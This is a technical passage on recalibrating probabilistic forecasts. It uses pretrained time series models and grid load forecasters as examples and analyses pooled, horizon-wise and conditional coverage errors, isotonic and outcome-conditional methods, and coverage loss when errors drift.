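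The proof sums the excess coverage over the horizons that have too much and, separately, the shortfall over the horizons that have too little. If the map reads a higher level, coverage rises or stays the same at every horizon, so the total error cannot fall below the original excess. If it reads a lower level, the total error cannot fall below the original shortfall. With any map, then, at least the smaller of the two sums remains. Pooling hides twice that smaller sum, because each point of excess cancels a point of shortfall, so at least half of the error that pooling hid must remain.

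A small pooled error can hide large errors at individual horizons. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the pretrained forecasting model Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but its coverage varied with the time of day and missed the nominal level by up to 38 points at some of the 48 horizons. The horizon-averaged error was 9.8 points. An isotonic map fitted on the earliest data raised the horizon-averaged error on the later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Load also has a strong daily cycle, so an operator should plot coverage by hour before trusting a pooled figure.

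### Errors that depend on the predicted value

The third result is that, for some forecasters, every map that removes the pooled calibration error raises the calibration error conditional on the predicted quantile by almost 50 percentage points.

The construction has two equally common kinds of day, A and B, and the forecaster predicts a median of 0 on both. On A days the outcome always falls below 0. On B days it does so 10% of the time. Pooled coverage of the median is (100 + 10) / 2 = 55%, a pooled error of 5 points. The conditional error is also 5 points, because every forecast has the same median and so all days fall into one group.

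To bring pooled coverage down to 50%, the map has to use a level between 0.25 and 0.375. At level 0.25, the forecast is −1 on A days and −0.5 on B days. All A outcomes fall below the forecast and no B outcomes do, so pooled coverage is exactly 50%. But the predicted value reveals whether a day is A or B, and coverage is 50 points off in each group. The conditional error has risen from 5 points to 50. Shrinking the 10% share brings this increase arbitrarily close to 50 points.

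Most of this rise comes from a change in what the measure can detect. Before the correction, coverage was already 50 points off on A days and 40 points off on B days, so the average error across the two kinds of day rose only from 45 to 50 points. The example mainly shows that a small conditional error can be falsely reassuring when different situations lead to the same forecast.

### Evidence from 14 pretrained models

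The same study measured these errors for 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations, each consisting of one dataset at one sampling frequency. The data came from energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing, and the models were not tuned to them. To estimate the conditional error, the study recorded a 1 when an outcome fell at or below the predicted quantile and a 0 otherwise, then ran an isotonic regression of these records on the predicted value. Here the regression does average neighbouring cases, as it does with a classifier's data. The conditioning gap is the conditional error minus the horizon-averaged error.

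The table shows results for five of the models, in percentage points. The values are averages over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and over the 55 configurations, except that the last column covers only the 49 configurations with at least two time series.

| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-averaged error | Conditional error | Horizon gap | Conditioning gap | Conditioning gap minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
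| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The horizon-averaged error exceeded the pooled error for 98% of model-dataset pairs, and was 40% larger on average. Part of the conditioning gap is noise, because isotonic regression fits some pattern even to random records. The study estimated this noise by shuffling the coverage records between series, and the last column shows the gap after subtracting it. In the same 49 configurations, the conditioning gap was statistically significant for 65% of pairs, and the horizon gap, which had a separate test, was significant for 82%. Horizon gaps grew with forecast length, from 1.7 points at about 49 steps to 4.7 at about 737.

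A conditioning gap of one or two points can hide large errors in the tails. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of the measured speeds were above its 90% quantile, where 10% should have been. The pooled errors in these two cases were 1.5 and 3.1 points. The pattern was milder in daily electricity data. When Moirai-Base's forecasts were in their highest fifth, 17% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile and 5% above the 90% quantile. When they were in their lowest fifth, 14% were above the 90% quantile. High forecasts were too high and low ones too low, so the errors cancelled when pooled.

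Isotonic recalibration, usually fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecasts, reduced the pooled error by 37% on average, the horizon-averaged error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%. The horizon gap grew by 24% because the map removed pooled error but left the cancellation between horizons. The conditioning gap fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 points in the pollution case and from 4.0 to 3.8 in the congestion case. The correction helped most where the error was shared. It reduced pooled error by 58% for Sundial-Base, whose 80% intervals had covered only 40% of outcomes, but by 12% for Moirai-Large. Some of the remaining error may come from changes between the calibration and test periods, since the test data came later in most configurations.

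### A separate map for each horizon

The simplest way to get below the floor is to fit one level map per horizon. Each map then corrects coverage at its own horizon, so errors at different horizons don't have to cancel out. The study suggests conditioning on the horizon as future work but does not test it.

Fitting a separate map for each horizon leaves less calibration data for each map. Half a year of day-ahead forecasts gives a pooled map 4,344 hours but each horizon's map only 181. If all hours were independent, splitting the pool would raise the standard error at the 95% level from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. In the opposite extreme, where all the hours of a day fall on the same side of their forecast quantiles, the pooled map's standard error is already 1.6 points and splitting doesn't increase it. Real load data lie somewhere in between, so separate maps lose less precision than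 a sample 24 times smaller would suggest.

Separate maps for each horizon are also likely to help when the forecaster is poor. With 181 independent outcomes per horizon, the expected sampling error averages about 2.5 points over the nine deciles, far below the horizon-averaged errors of 8 to 17 points in the table. If the forecaster's errors are already within two or three points at every horizon, the extra maps would mostly add noise. Fitting one map to each block of four neighbouring hours is a reasonable compromise, with 724 outcomes per map.

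Splitting one year of data by both horizon and season leaves about 90 outcomes per map, fewer than the 99 that a conformal correction needs for a finite 99% quantile. A separate map for each horizon still corrects forecasts of 70 GW and 100 GW at that horizon in the same way, so it can't fix errors that depend on the predicted value.

### Isotonic distributional regression

Isotonic distributional regression fits a new distribution for each value of a predictor x, such as the forecast median, assuming only that a higher x makes high outcomes more likely. For each threshold y, it labels every calibration case 1 if the outcome is at or below y and 0 otherwise, then finds the sequence closest to these labels that never increases with x. Doing this for every threshold gives a full distribution for each x. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) proves that exactly one solution satisfying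 this assumption minimises the CRPS on the calibration data.

Suppose four past hours had forecast medians of 80, 85, 90 and 95 GW and actual loads of 82, 81, 93 and 91 GW. At the threshold of 81 GW the records are 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means the load was at or below the threshold. The first two are out of order, so the regression averages them, giving 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. At 91 GW the records 1, 1, 0, 1 become 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5. After recalibration, a forecast of 80 or 85 GW gives equal probability to loads of 81 and 82 GW, and a forecast of 90 or 95 GW gives equal probability to 91 and 93 GW.

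A level map keeps the shape and position of the base forecast and changes its probability labels by one rule for all forecasts. Isotonic distributional regression uses only the order of the forecasts and takes everything else from the outcomes. If loads average 97 GW after forecasts of 100 GW, the new distribution is centred near 97 GW, which is the correction the electricity and pollution forecasts needed. For Allen and colleagues' forecaster with the misplaced centre, isotonic distributional regression produced 90% intervals with an average width of 3.86, against 4.57 for a level map, though they measured this on the same 1,000 cases they used for the fit.

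When the median is its only predictor, however, the method ignores the base forecast's information about which days are more uncertain. Allen and colleagues use both ends of the interval as predictors, but then one forecast ranks above another only if both of its ends are higher. Nested intervals therefore can't be ranked, and each unranked pair reduces the effective sample. The fitted distribution also assigns zero probability to any load above the highest one in the calibration set.

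Allen and colleagues recommend an effective sample of at least 500 cases for measuring miscalibration. The method's error also falls more slowly than a level map's as data is added. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves that the method's squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error in an estimated probability therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a level map.

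Isotonic distributional regression has had modest results on electricity prices. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) uses it to turn single-number price forecasts into distributions, alongside conformal prediction and quantile regression averaging, which fits quantiles to a combination of forecasts. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) calls the method's stand-alone performance in this field "rather disappointing" and proposes an isotonic form of quantile regression averaging instead. That paper fits its corrections on a 364-day window, which would give a separate isotonic distributional regression for each hour of the day only 364 cases, fewer than the recommended 500.

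### Outcome-conditional recalibration

Operators often care most about a particular range of outcomes, such as loads above 100 GW. Coverage in hours picked for their high load is not a fair test, even of a perfect forecaster. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, solve this by restricting the forecast to the same range. For a range from a to b, the restricted forecast is

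F_ab(y) = (F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a))

For a perfect forecaster, the values F_ab(Y) for outcomes inside the range are uniform, so any departure from uniformity is a real error. Wessel and Allen also require the average forecast probability of the range to equal the share of outcomes that fall in it.

Their correction has three steps:

1. Divide all possible outcomes into ranges and fit a separate level map in each, using the restricted PIT values of the outcomes that fell there.
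2. Multiply the forecast probability of each range by a constant, the same for all forecasts, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Choose the constants so that the average probability of each range matches its frequency.
3. Join the corrected pieces into one continuous distribution.

Suppose the constant is 1 for loads below 100 GW and 1.65 for loads above. A forecast that gave the upper range a probability of 5% now gives it 0.0825 / (0.95 + 0.0825) = 8.0%, and one that gave it 1% now gives it 1.6%. The user doesn't need to know in advance which range the load will fall in, because the corrected forecast is an ordinary distribution from which any quantile can be read.

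Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten public datasets with five ranges each. On the largest, with 45,730 cases, an ordinary level map cut the pooled error of a Bayesian regression from 0.0176 to 0.0001, but the average error within the five ranges fell only from 0.445 to 0.328. Outcome-conditional recalibration reduced the average error within the ranges to 0.0006. Its pooled error was usually slightly higher than the ordinary map's. Applying an ordinary map afterwards removed most of that difference but made the errors within the ranges somewhat larger.

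They then corrected a neural network's forecasts of German day-ahead electricity prices for 2019 and 2020, with negative prices as one of the ranges. They refitted every correction each week on the previous 182 days.

| Correction | CRPS (€/MWh) | Pooled error | Error within negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.061 |
| Ordinary level map | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.064 |
| Neural recalibrator that conditions on the forecast | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
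| Outcome-conditional | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

The network was already well calibrated over all prices, so the ordinary map had almost nothing to correct. The network predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred but overstated how far below zero they would go. Only the outcome-conditional method corrected this, and it raised the CRPS by about 2%. The neural recalibrator doubled the error within negative prices, although in theory it should have fixed it, because calibration given the whole forecast implies calibration within every range of outcomes.

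Fitting a separate correction to each range leaves the rarest range with the least data. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, so a 182-day window holds about 83 such hours on average, and several of them may come from the same day. Wessel and Allen find that more ranges generally improve pooled calibration, provided that each range has enough outcomes. The trade-off is severe for the highest loads, because the top 1% of hours in half a year is only 43 hours, and a single heatwave could supply most of them.

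## Why a fixed correction loses coverage when the system changes

A static calibrator is fitted once, so it corrects today's forecasts for the errors of the calibration period. If the forecast errors have changed since then, the correction is wrong, and a short extension of the earlier calibration proof gives the size of the mistake.

### Coverage after drift

Let G₀ be the distribution function of the PIT values in the calibration period, and let G₁ be their distribution function now. The corrected quantile at level τ is F⁻¹(G₀⁻¹(τ)), so

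coverage(τ) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(G₀⁻¹(τ)))

= P(F(Y) ≤ G₀⁻¹(τ))

= G₁(G₀⁻¹(τ))

The second line applies F to both sides, and the third uses the definition of G₁. If G₁ equals G₀, the two functions cancel and coverage is τ. Otherwise, let p = G₀⁻¹(τ) be the level at which the map reads the base forecast. The coverage gap is then G₁(p) − G₀(p), the vertical distance between the new and old reliability curves at p. As τ runs from 0 to 1, so does p. The largest gap at any level is therefore

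max over p of |G₁(p) − G₀(p)|

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between G₀ and G₁. The derivation needs continuous, increasing distribution functions and a calibration set large enough to determine G₀.

Research on conformal prediction has the same result. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) expresses coverage as the new error distribution evaluated at the old threshold, and *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the coverage gap by the same distance.

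Suppose a forecaster always states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 GW, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.25 GW. The raw 90% interval is the median ±1.64 GW and covers 81% of outcomes. The PIT values have the distribution function G₀(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / 1.25), so the map uses the base forecast's quantile at level Φ(1.25 × 1.645) = 0.98 as the recalibrated 95% quantile. The interval widens to ±2.06 GW and covers 90%. The table shows what happens if the errors then change while the forecaster and the map stay the same.

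| Errors now | Raw 90% interval covers | Corrected 90% interval covers | Corrected 95% quantile covers | Largest gap at any level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 1.25 GW (no change) | 81% | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| Spread 1.6 GW | 70% | 80% | 90% | 5.9 |
| Spread 1.0 GW | 90% | 96% | 98% | 5.4 |
| Spread 1.25 GW, load 0.8 GW higher than forecast on average | 73% | 83% | 84% | 25.1 |

When the spread grows to 1.6 GW, the corrected 90% interval misses 20% of outcomes instead of 10%. It is still better than the raw interval, because the map corrects the overconfidence that was there from the start. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance limits the coverage error of a single quantile, but an interval has two ends, so its error can be up to twice that limit. Here no quantile is off by more than 5.9 points, but the interval loses 10 points of coverage.

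With the bias of 0.8 GW, the interval loses 7 points of coverage, a smaller loss, but 16% of outcomes now lie above it and 1% below. An operator who buys upward reserve to the top of the interval therefore runs short three times as often as planned. The corrected median is even further off, with only 26% of outcomes below it instead of 50%.

At extreme levels, a small gap in percentage points can also be a large change in risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* notes that Great Britain sizes its reserves to suffice in all but about four hours a year, a level of 99.95%. In the example, if the spread grows to 1.6 GW, load exceeds the corrected 99.95% quantile in 0.5% of hours. The gap is less than half a percentage point, but the operator runs short in about 44 hours a year instead of four.

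### Changes that do no harm

The coverage formula depends only on the PIT distributions. Load, prices and weather can all change greatly, and the map still gives the right pooled coverage as long as the PIT values keep their distribution. This happens, for instance, if a new suburb adds 5 GW of load but the forecaster accounts for it and its errors stay as they were, or if errors and the forecaster's stated spread both grow by half. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes this point for conformal methods generally, in that any shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the scores, the measure of error that the method uses. For a level map, the score is the PIT value.

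*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* reaches the same conclusion from the forecasting side. It argues that the quantiles need updating only when the distribution of the residuals, the central forecast's errors, changes. A central forecast that adapts can account for much of the drift. The study uses a Kalman filter, which revises a model's coefficients after each observation, and the residuals keep a stable distribution if the filter's assumptions about how the system changes are right.

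The formula applies only to pooled coverage. If summer errors grew while winter errors shrank, the pooled PIT distribution could stay the same, and a reliability diagram for the whole year would then not show either change.

### When the correction makes forecasts worse

In the table's third row, the spread of the errors shrinks to 1.0 GW, exactly the spread the forecaster states. The raw forecast would now be perfectly calibrated, but the map still widens it, so the 90% interval covers 96% of outcomes and the operator buys 25% more upward reserve than necessary.

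Without the map, the largest gap at any level is the distance between G₁ and the uniform distribution, because a calibrated forecast has uniform PIT values. With the map, it is the distance between G₁ and G₀. By this measure, the map does harm when the current PIT distribution is closer to uniform than to the calibration-period distribution. In the example, the 90% interval is more accurate with the map as long as the error spread stays above about 1.1 GW. Below that, the operator would do better to switch the map off.

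If the calibration period was a mild spring with an error spread of only 0.8 GW, the forecaster looks underconfident, so the map narrows the 90% interval from ±1.64 to ±1.32 GW. If the spread then rises to 1.25 GW in summer, the corrected interval covers 71% of outcomes, compared with 81% for the raw one. A map that narrows intervals deserves more suspicion than one that widens them, because too little reserve threatens supply, whereas too much costs money. This is particularly true if the calibration set contains no difficult months.

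### What changes on a grid

**Error spread.** Rooftop solar panels reduce the load on the grid, and passing clouds bring that load back. If cloud forecasts add an independent error of 1 GW to the original 1.25 GW, the combined spread is √(1.25² + 1²) = 1.6 GW, as in the second row of the table. Heat pumps also increase the spread because they make load more sensitive to temperature, so the same temperature forecast error produces a larger load forecast error.

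**Bias.** A data centre that draws a steady 0.8 GW and is missing from the forecaster's data produces the case in the fourth row on the day it reaches full power. Electric vehicle charging has a similar effect, but it grows more slowly and occurs mostly in the evening. If charging load that the forecast model has not learned reaches 0.8 GW in four evening hours and is negligible in the other twenty, the 90% interval covers 83% of outcomes in those evening hours, when load is often highest, but 89% over the whole day.

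Coverage can fall when the mix of conditions changes, even if the errors in each kind of hour stay the same. Suppose the corrected 90% quantile covers 96% of summer hours and 84% of winter hours, and the calibration set contained equal numbers of both. Pooled coverage is 90%. In a period with 80% winter hours, it falls to 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 84 = 86.4%. The loss of 3.6 points is the change in winter's share (30 points) times the difference in coverage between the seasons (12 points). Heat pumps can cause such a change permanently by extending the heating season, so that more hours behave like winter ones. If coverage had been 90% in both seasons, a change in their shares would not have affected pooled coverage. Separate maps for each season therefore protect against this kind of drift, provided each has enough data.

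The forecasting system can change even when the load remains as predictable as before. An operator might retrain the base forecaster so that it correctly states a spread of 1.25 GW. If the old map stays in place, it widens the new 90% interval by another 25%, to ±2.57 GW, and coverage rises to 96%, as in the third row. When the current forecaster is perfectly calibrated, G₁ is uniform and coverage at level τ is G₀⁻¹(τ), so the old correction introduces an error. Any retraining should therefore include fitting a new map.

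Inputs can change even when the model doesn't. Debnath and Mia evaluated their network with weather observations but point out that it would have to use weather forecasts in operation. Those forecasts have errors, so a map fitted on observed weather would probably produce intervals that are too narrow from the first day. Processing mistakes, such as those that led ERCOT to understate uncertainty in 2026, can have the same effect.

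Several of these changes usually happen at once. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* lists long-term changes (local generation, demand response, and the electrification of heat and transport) and sudden ones (the coronavirus crisis and Europe's jump in electricity prices). Debnath and Mia say their static isotonic stage will need retraining as electrification, electric vehicles and renewables change the grid.

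### Gradual, abrupt and seasonal change

The speed of the drift determines how easily an operator can notice it. Suppose the error spread in the example grows from 1.25 to 1.6 GW over five years, by 0.07 GW a year. Coverage of the corrected 90% interval then falls by about two points a year:

| Years since the fit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error spread (GW) | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
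| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

The operator could easily mistake the first year's two-point loss of coverage for chance. If the errors within each day are so closely related that a day counts as one observation, coverage measured over a year has a standard error of 1.6 points.

An abrupt change reduces coverage all at once. When the 0.8 GW data centre starts up, the share of outcomes above the interval rises overnight from 5% to 16%, and a few weeks of data should be enough to detect the change. With a static calibrator, coverage does not recover unless the change reverses, as some of the demand changes during the pandemic did.

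Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) simulated both patterns in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They predicted 2,000 outcomes in sequence with a linear regression and built 90% intervals by conformal prediction, giving all past data equal weight. Coverage was 90.0% when the relationship between inputs and outcomes stayed fixed. It averaged 83.5% when the relationship changed abruptly at two points, and 83.8% when the relationship shifted steadily from its initial form to its final one. Coverage dropped steeply after each abrupt change, but declined slowly throughout the steady shift. Their method had an advantage over a static calibrator because it added every new outcome to its data.

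Seasonal change recurs every year, so a map fitted on one half of the year will be wrong in the other half and right again when the first half returns. If the spread is 1.25 GW in the calibration season and 1.6 GW in the other, coverage alternates between 90% and 80% and averages 85%. Fitting the map on a full year would bring the average close to 90%, but the intervals would be too wide in the calm season and too narrow in the difficult one. The remaining problem is that errors differ between groups, which is not drift in the pooled sense and can't be solved with one map.

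With less than a year of calibration data, an operator can't distinguish seasonal change from lasting change. If coverage falls from 90% to 80% between spring and summer, the operator can't tell from those data alone whether to wait for autumn or refit the map.

### The bound for data that are not exchangeable

The coverage formula assumes that PIT values follow a single distribution throughout the calibration period and a single, possibly different, distribution now. Barber and colleagues prove a bound for conformal prediction that makes no assumptions about how the data arise, so the errors may depend on one another and each may have a different distribution.

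Take the list of n calibration errors followed by the new error, and call it R. Then exchange the new case with calibration case i and compute the list again, calling it Rⁱ. If the data are exchangeable, R and Rⁱ have the same distribution. If they aren't, the total variation distance measures the difference. This distance, d(R, Rⁱ), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound for ordinary conformal prediction is

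loss of coverage ≤ (d(R, R¹) + … + d(R, Rⁿ)) / (n + 1)

With exchangeable data, every term is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the errors have no ties, the bound also limits excess coverage, apart from an extra 1 / (n + 1). The bound can't be used to predict whether coverage will be too low or too high. In Barber and colleagues' example of a changing variance, coverage is too low when the variance rises and too high when it falls, as in the second and third rows of the table.

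This bound is general, but it can be loose. For the forecaster in the example, the conformal interval based on absolute errors is also ±2.06 GW. The total variation distance between errors with spreads of 1.25 and 1.6 GW is 0.119. If the errors are independent, swapping two of them changes the distribution of the list by a total variation distance of at most 2 × 0.119 − 0.119² = 0.22. The bound therefore guarantees coverage of at least 90% − 22% = 68%, while actual coverage is 80%.

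*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) gives a sharper bound when all calibration errors share one distribution. The coverage loss is at most the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between that distribution and the distribution of the new error. For the absolute errors in the example, this distance is also 0.119, so coverage is at least 78%, close to the actual 80%.

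Barber and colleagues emphasise that their bound compares lists of errors, although a simpler version compares the raw data. The raw data include every input, such as temperature and time of day, and these can drift a great deal without affecting the errors. In one of their examples, the inputs follow a time series, so the raw data are not exchangeable, but the noise around a linear relationship stays the same. The distance between the lists of errors shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the distance between the raw data does not. Similarly, coverage in the formula depends on drift in the PIT values, and the system can drift without changing them.

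In another of their examples, the probability of a yes-or-no outcome alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε from one step to the next. Anyone could detect this pattern in a long series, so the sequence is far from exchangeable. But swapping any two cases makes little difference, and coverage falls by at most 4ε, or four percentage points if ε is 0.01.

An operator can't calculate either result ahead of time, since both require the distribution of errors that haven't happened yet. Once outcomes arrive, the operator can estimate G₁ and use the formula. The bound is more useful for designing methods, because it also holds when calibration cases are weighted unequally, and it becomes small when the cases most like the present have the most weight. Barber and colleagues leave open whether one can tell from a given dataset that coverage is likely to hold, and note that no method can guarantee coverage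 if the new data don't resemble the old.

### Do flexible maps suffer more?

Drift seems likely to harm an isotonic map more than a simpler one such as Platt scaling, because the isotonic map fits every detail of the calibration period, including those that won't last.

To test the argument, let Ĝ be the fitted map, whatever its form, and let p = Ĝ⁻¹(τ) be the level it reads. The coverage gap then splits into two parts:

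coverage gap = (G₁(p) − G₀(p)) + (G₀(p) − Ĝ(p))

The first part is drift, which would be there even if the forecaster knew G₀ exactly. The second is the error in estimating G₀, and the map's flexibility matters mainly here. In the running example, a map that stretches the intervals by a single factor has the right shape. Fitted on 181 independent outcomes, it has a standard error of 0.9 points at the 95% level, against 1.6 for the isotonic map. Both errors are small compared with the 4.9 points of coverage that the 95% quantile loses when the spread grows to 1.6 GW.

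A simple map can also have the wrong shape before any drift occurs. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023), a paper on classifiers, notes that Platt scaling offers a limited family of corrections and can fail even when the data don't change.

A map that can only stretch intervals symmetrically is safer than an isotonic map when the bias in the calibration period is temporary. Suppose load was 0.8 GW above the forecast on average during that period. The isotonic map corrects for this by moving the whole interval up 0.8 GW. When the bias disappears, coverage falls to 83%, with most misses below the interval. The stretching map can't shift the interval, so it widens it to ±2.44 GW, which covers 95% of outcomes once the bias has gone. If the bias persists, however, the isotonic map's shift is correct, while the stretching map leaves 9.5% of outcomes above its interval and 0.5% below.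 Choosing the stretching map therefore assumes that biases are temporary. Platt scaling doesn't require this assumption, because its second parameter can shift forecasts up or down.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* allows a direct comparison, because it fitted the same maps on a random 20% of the forecasts as well as on the earliest 20%. With each of the 14 models counted equally, the average reductions in pooled error were:

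| Map | Random calibration set | Earliest data as calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 62% | 30% |
| Platt scaling | 56% | 27% |

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both kept just under half of their gain when applied to later data. Isotonic regression reduced the pooled error more than Platt scaling for all 14 models under both splits, though often by a small margin. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of time, because 11 of the 42 dataset configurations contain only one forecast per series and the study had to split those by series.

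The maps also largely failed on the same combinations of model and dataset, and the data used for the fit mattered much more than the form of the curve. When fitted on the earliest data, the isotonic map failed to improve the horizon-averaged error for 38% of combinations. Choosing the best method for each combination in hindsight would have lowered this only to 37%. When fitted on randomly selected data, the isotonic map failed for 20%.

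Older work on image classifiers found a similar problem. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020), the calibration error of standard corrections grew as the test images became less like the calibration images. Fitting the corrections on deliberately distorted images prevented most of this increase, especially with isotonic regression, a flexible method. Distorted images can stand in for future ones because researchers know roughly how images degrade. A grid operator has no comparable way to simulate a future year's loads and has to rely on recent outcomes.

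## How much coverage fixed calibrators have lost in practice

Studies rarely measure the loss in the most direct way, which is to fit a level map once, leave it unchanged and record its coverage for several years. Wessel and Allen, for example, refitted their corrections of German electricity prices every week, so their results don't measure how much coverage an unchanged map would have lost. The closest substitute is to compare two calibration sets of the same size, one drawn at random from the whole period and the other taken from its start. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports this comparison for its 14 pretrained models.

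### Calibrating on the past instead of on a random sample

The experiment used the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, where a window is one forecast covering all its horizons. It fitted the isotonic map on 20% of the windows and tested it on the other 80%. The first three rows of the table show how much the map reduced each error on the test data.

| | Random 20% | Earliest 20% |
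|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pooled error | 67% | 37% |
| Reduction in horizon-averaged error | 35% | 19% |
| Reduction in conditional error | 24% | 15% |
| Model-dataset pairs whose horizon-averaged error improved | 80% | 62% |

The 67% and 37% are reductions in the average error over all pairs, so badly calibrated models count for more here than in the per-model averages of the previous section (62% and 30%). The last row probably understates the effect of time, because the study had to split eleven configurations by series in both versions. If those eleven gave about the same result in both versions, the whole 18-point fall comes from the other 31, where it averages about 24 points.

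For three of the models, the study gives the pooled error before correction over these 42 configurations. Applying the percentage reductions to these errors gives the approximate error that remains, in percentage points:

| Model | Before correction | After, random 20% | After, earliest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 4.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 10.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 |

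Fitting the map on a random calibration set leaves a little over two points of error, whatever the model's original error, while fitting it on the earliest data leaves four to six. Even the older map is a large improvement for Sundial-Base, but it gains Moirai-Base almost nothing, because that model's original error was barely larger than what remains. A map fitted on old data is therefore worth keeping for a forecaster with 10 points of error, but of doubtful value for one with 4.

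The study's explanation is that random calibration windows lie between the test windows in time, which "likely" makes them more representative of the test period. This could be true even without lasting drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quantile's monthly coverage varies with a standard deviation of 5 points but has no trend. The first 20% of a year is about two and a half months, and average coverage in those months will typically differ from the average over the rest of the year by about 3 points. A random 20% of days includes days from every month, so its average will be very close to that of the test days. The map fitted on the past would then do about 3 points worse, similar to the 2 to 4 point differences in the table, although the system is stable in the long run.

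An operator can't calibrate on days between the days to be forecast, so the 67% is an upper reference point, and the 37% is closer to what a frozen map would achieve in use.

One case where a fixed calibrator worked was daily traffic speeds in Seattle. Before correction, the 90% intervals of the model Chronos-2 covered 77% of outcomes in the later windows. In the earliest windows, 5% of outcomes had fallen below the model's 0.021 quantile and 95% below its 0.975 quantile. Using these two quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval raised coverage on the later windows to 91%. A frozen map could correct this error because the forecaster was overconfident in the same way in both periods.

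On the hourly version of the same data, the map raised Moirai-Small's horizon-averaged error by 1.2 points, as described earlier. The main cause was that coverage differed between hours, but change over time seems to have played a small part too. Relabeling a quantile can't change its error at any horizon by more than the change in its label, so the map must have moved the labels by at least 1.2 points on average. The new labels are the coverages in the earliest windows, so the pooled error there was at least 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 over the whole dataset. The earliest windows were slightly unrepresentative, though a difference this small could be chance.

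### A load forecaster up to 30 months after calibration

Debnath and Mia fitted their isotonic map on January to June 2021 and tested it on 2022 and 2023, when the map was 6 to 30 months old. On all five grids, the calibrated network's 90% intervals covered between 90.2% and 90.6% of outcomes. Taken at face value, these results show that the map kept its coverage for two and a half years without refitting.

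The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raw forecasts needed little correction. Without the map, the network's 90% intervals already covered 89.9% of outcomes in the test years on the PJM grid, which serves the US mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. A map that hardly changes the forecasts will keep good coverage for as long as the raw forecasts do. The data therefore can't show how coverage would have changed over time with a larger correction.

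Debnath and Mia also report only averages over the two test years, so a steady fall in coverage from 92.4% to 88.4% would give the same figure as constant coverage of 90.4%. They expect the static map to need retraining but don't report how coverage changed as the map aged. They say the network's calibration stayed stable through unusual years, including those of the 2020 pandemic and Winter Storm Uri in 2021. However, the chart they cite shows monthly electricity demand rather than coverage, and 2020 is in the training period.

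Two of the paper's tables give different sizes for the correction. Coverage of a 90% interval should equal the coverage of the 95% quantile minus that of the 5% quantile, which gives 93.8 − 4.3 = 89.5% before calibration and 95.1 − 5.0 = 90.1% after, an improvement of 0.6 points. The table that adds the model's components one at a time has 89.9% and 90.4%, an improvement of 0.5 points. The differences between the tables, 0.4 points before calibration and 0.3 after, are too large to come from rounding and at least half as large as the improvement from calibration.

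A more serious problem is that Debnath and Mia's coverage figure for Uri comes from data they used for calibration. They call the storm the most extreme cold event in their test data and report that the network's 90% intervals covered 88.9% of outcomes during it, against 58.3% for a simpler network that gives only point forecasts. But Uri struck Texas in February 2021, and the test data begin in January 2022. February 2021 falls in the six months they used to fit the map and decide when to stop training, so the 88.9% can't show how well a frozen map works in an unfamiliar storm. Their average coverage of 90.1% for cold snaps may include Uri as well.

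One of their comparison models also uses a frozen correction, adding conformal intervals computed once from the calibration data to a network's point forecasts. These intervals covered 90.1% of outcomes on the PJM grid, 90.0% in Texas, 90.3% in Germany, 89.8% in France and 90.2% in Great Britain. Averaged over the five grids, coverage fell only to 88.7% in heatwaves and 89.1% in cold snaps, but the evaluation ran from January to June and so missed any heatwaves in July and August.

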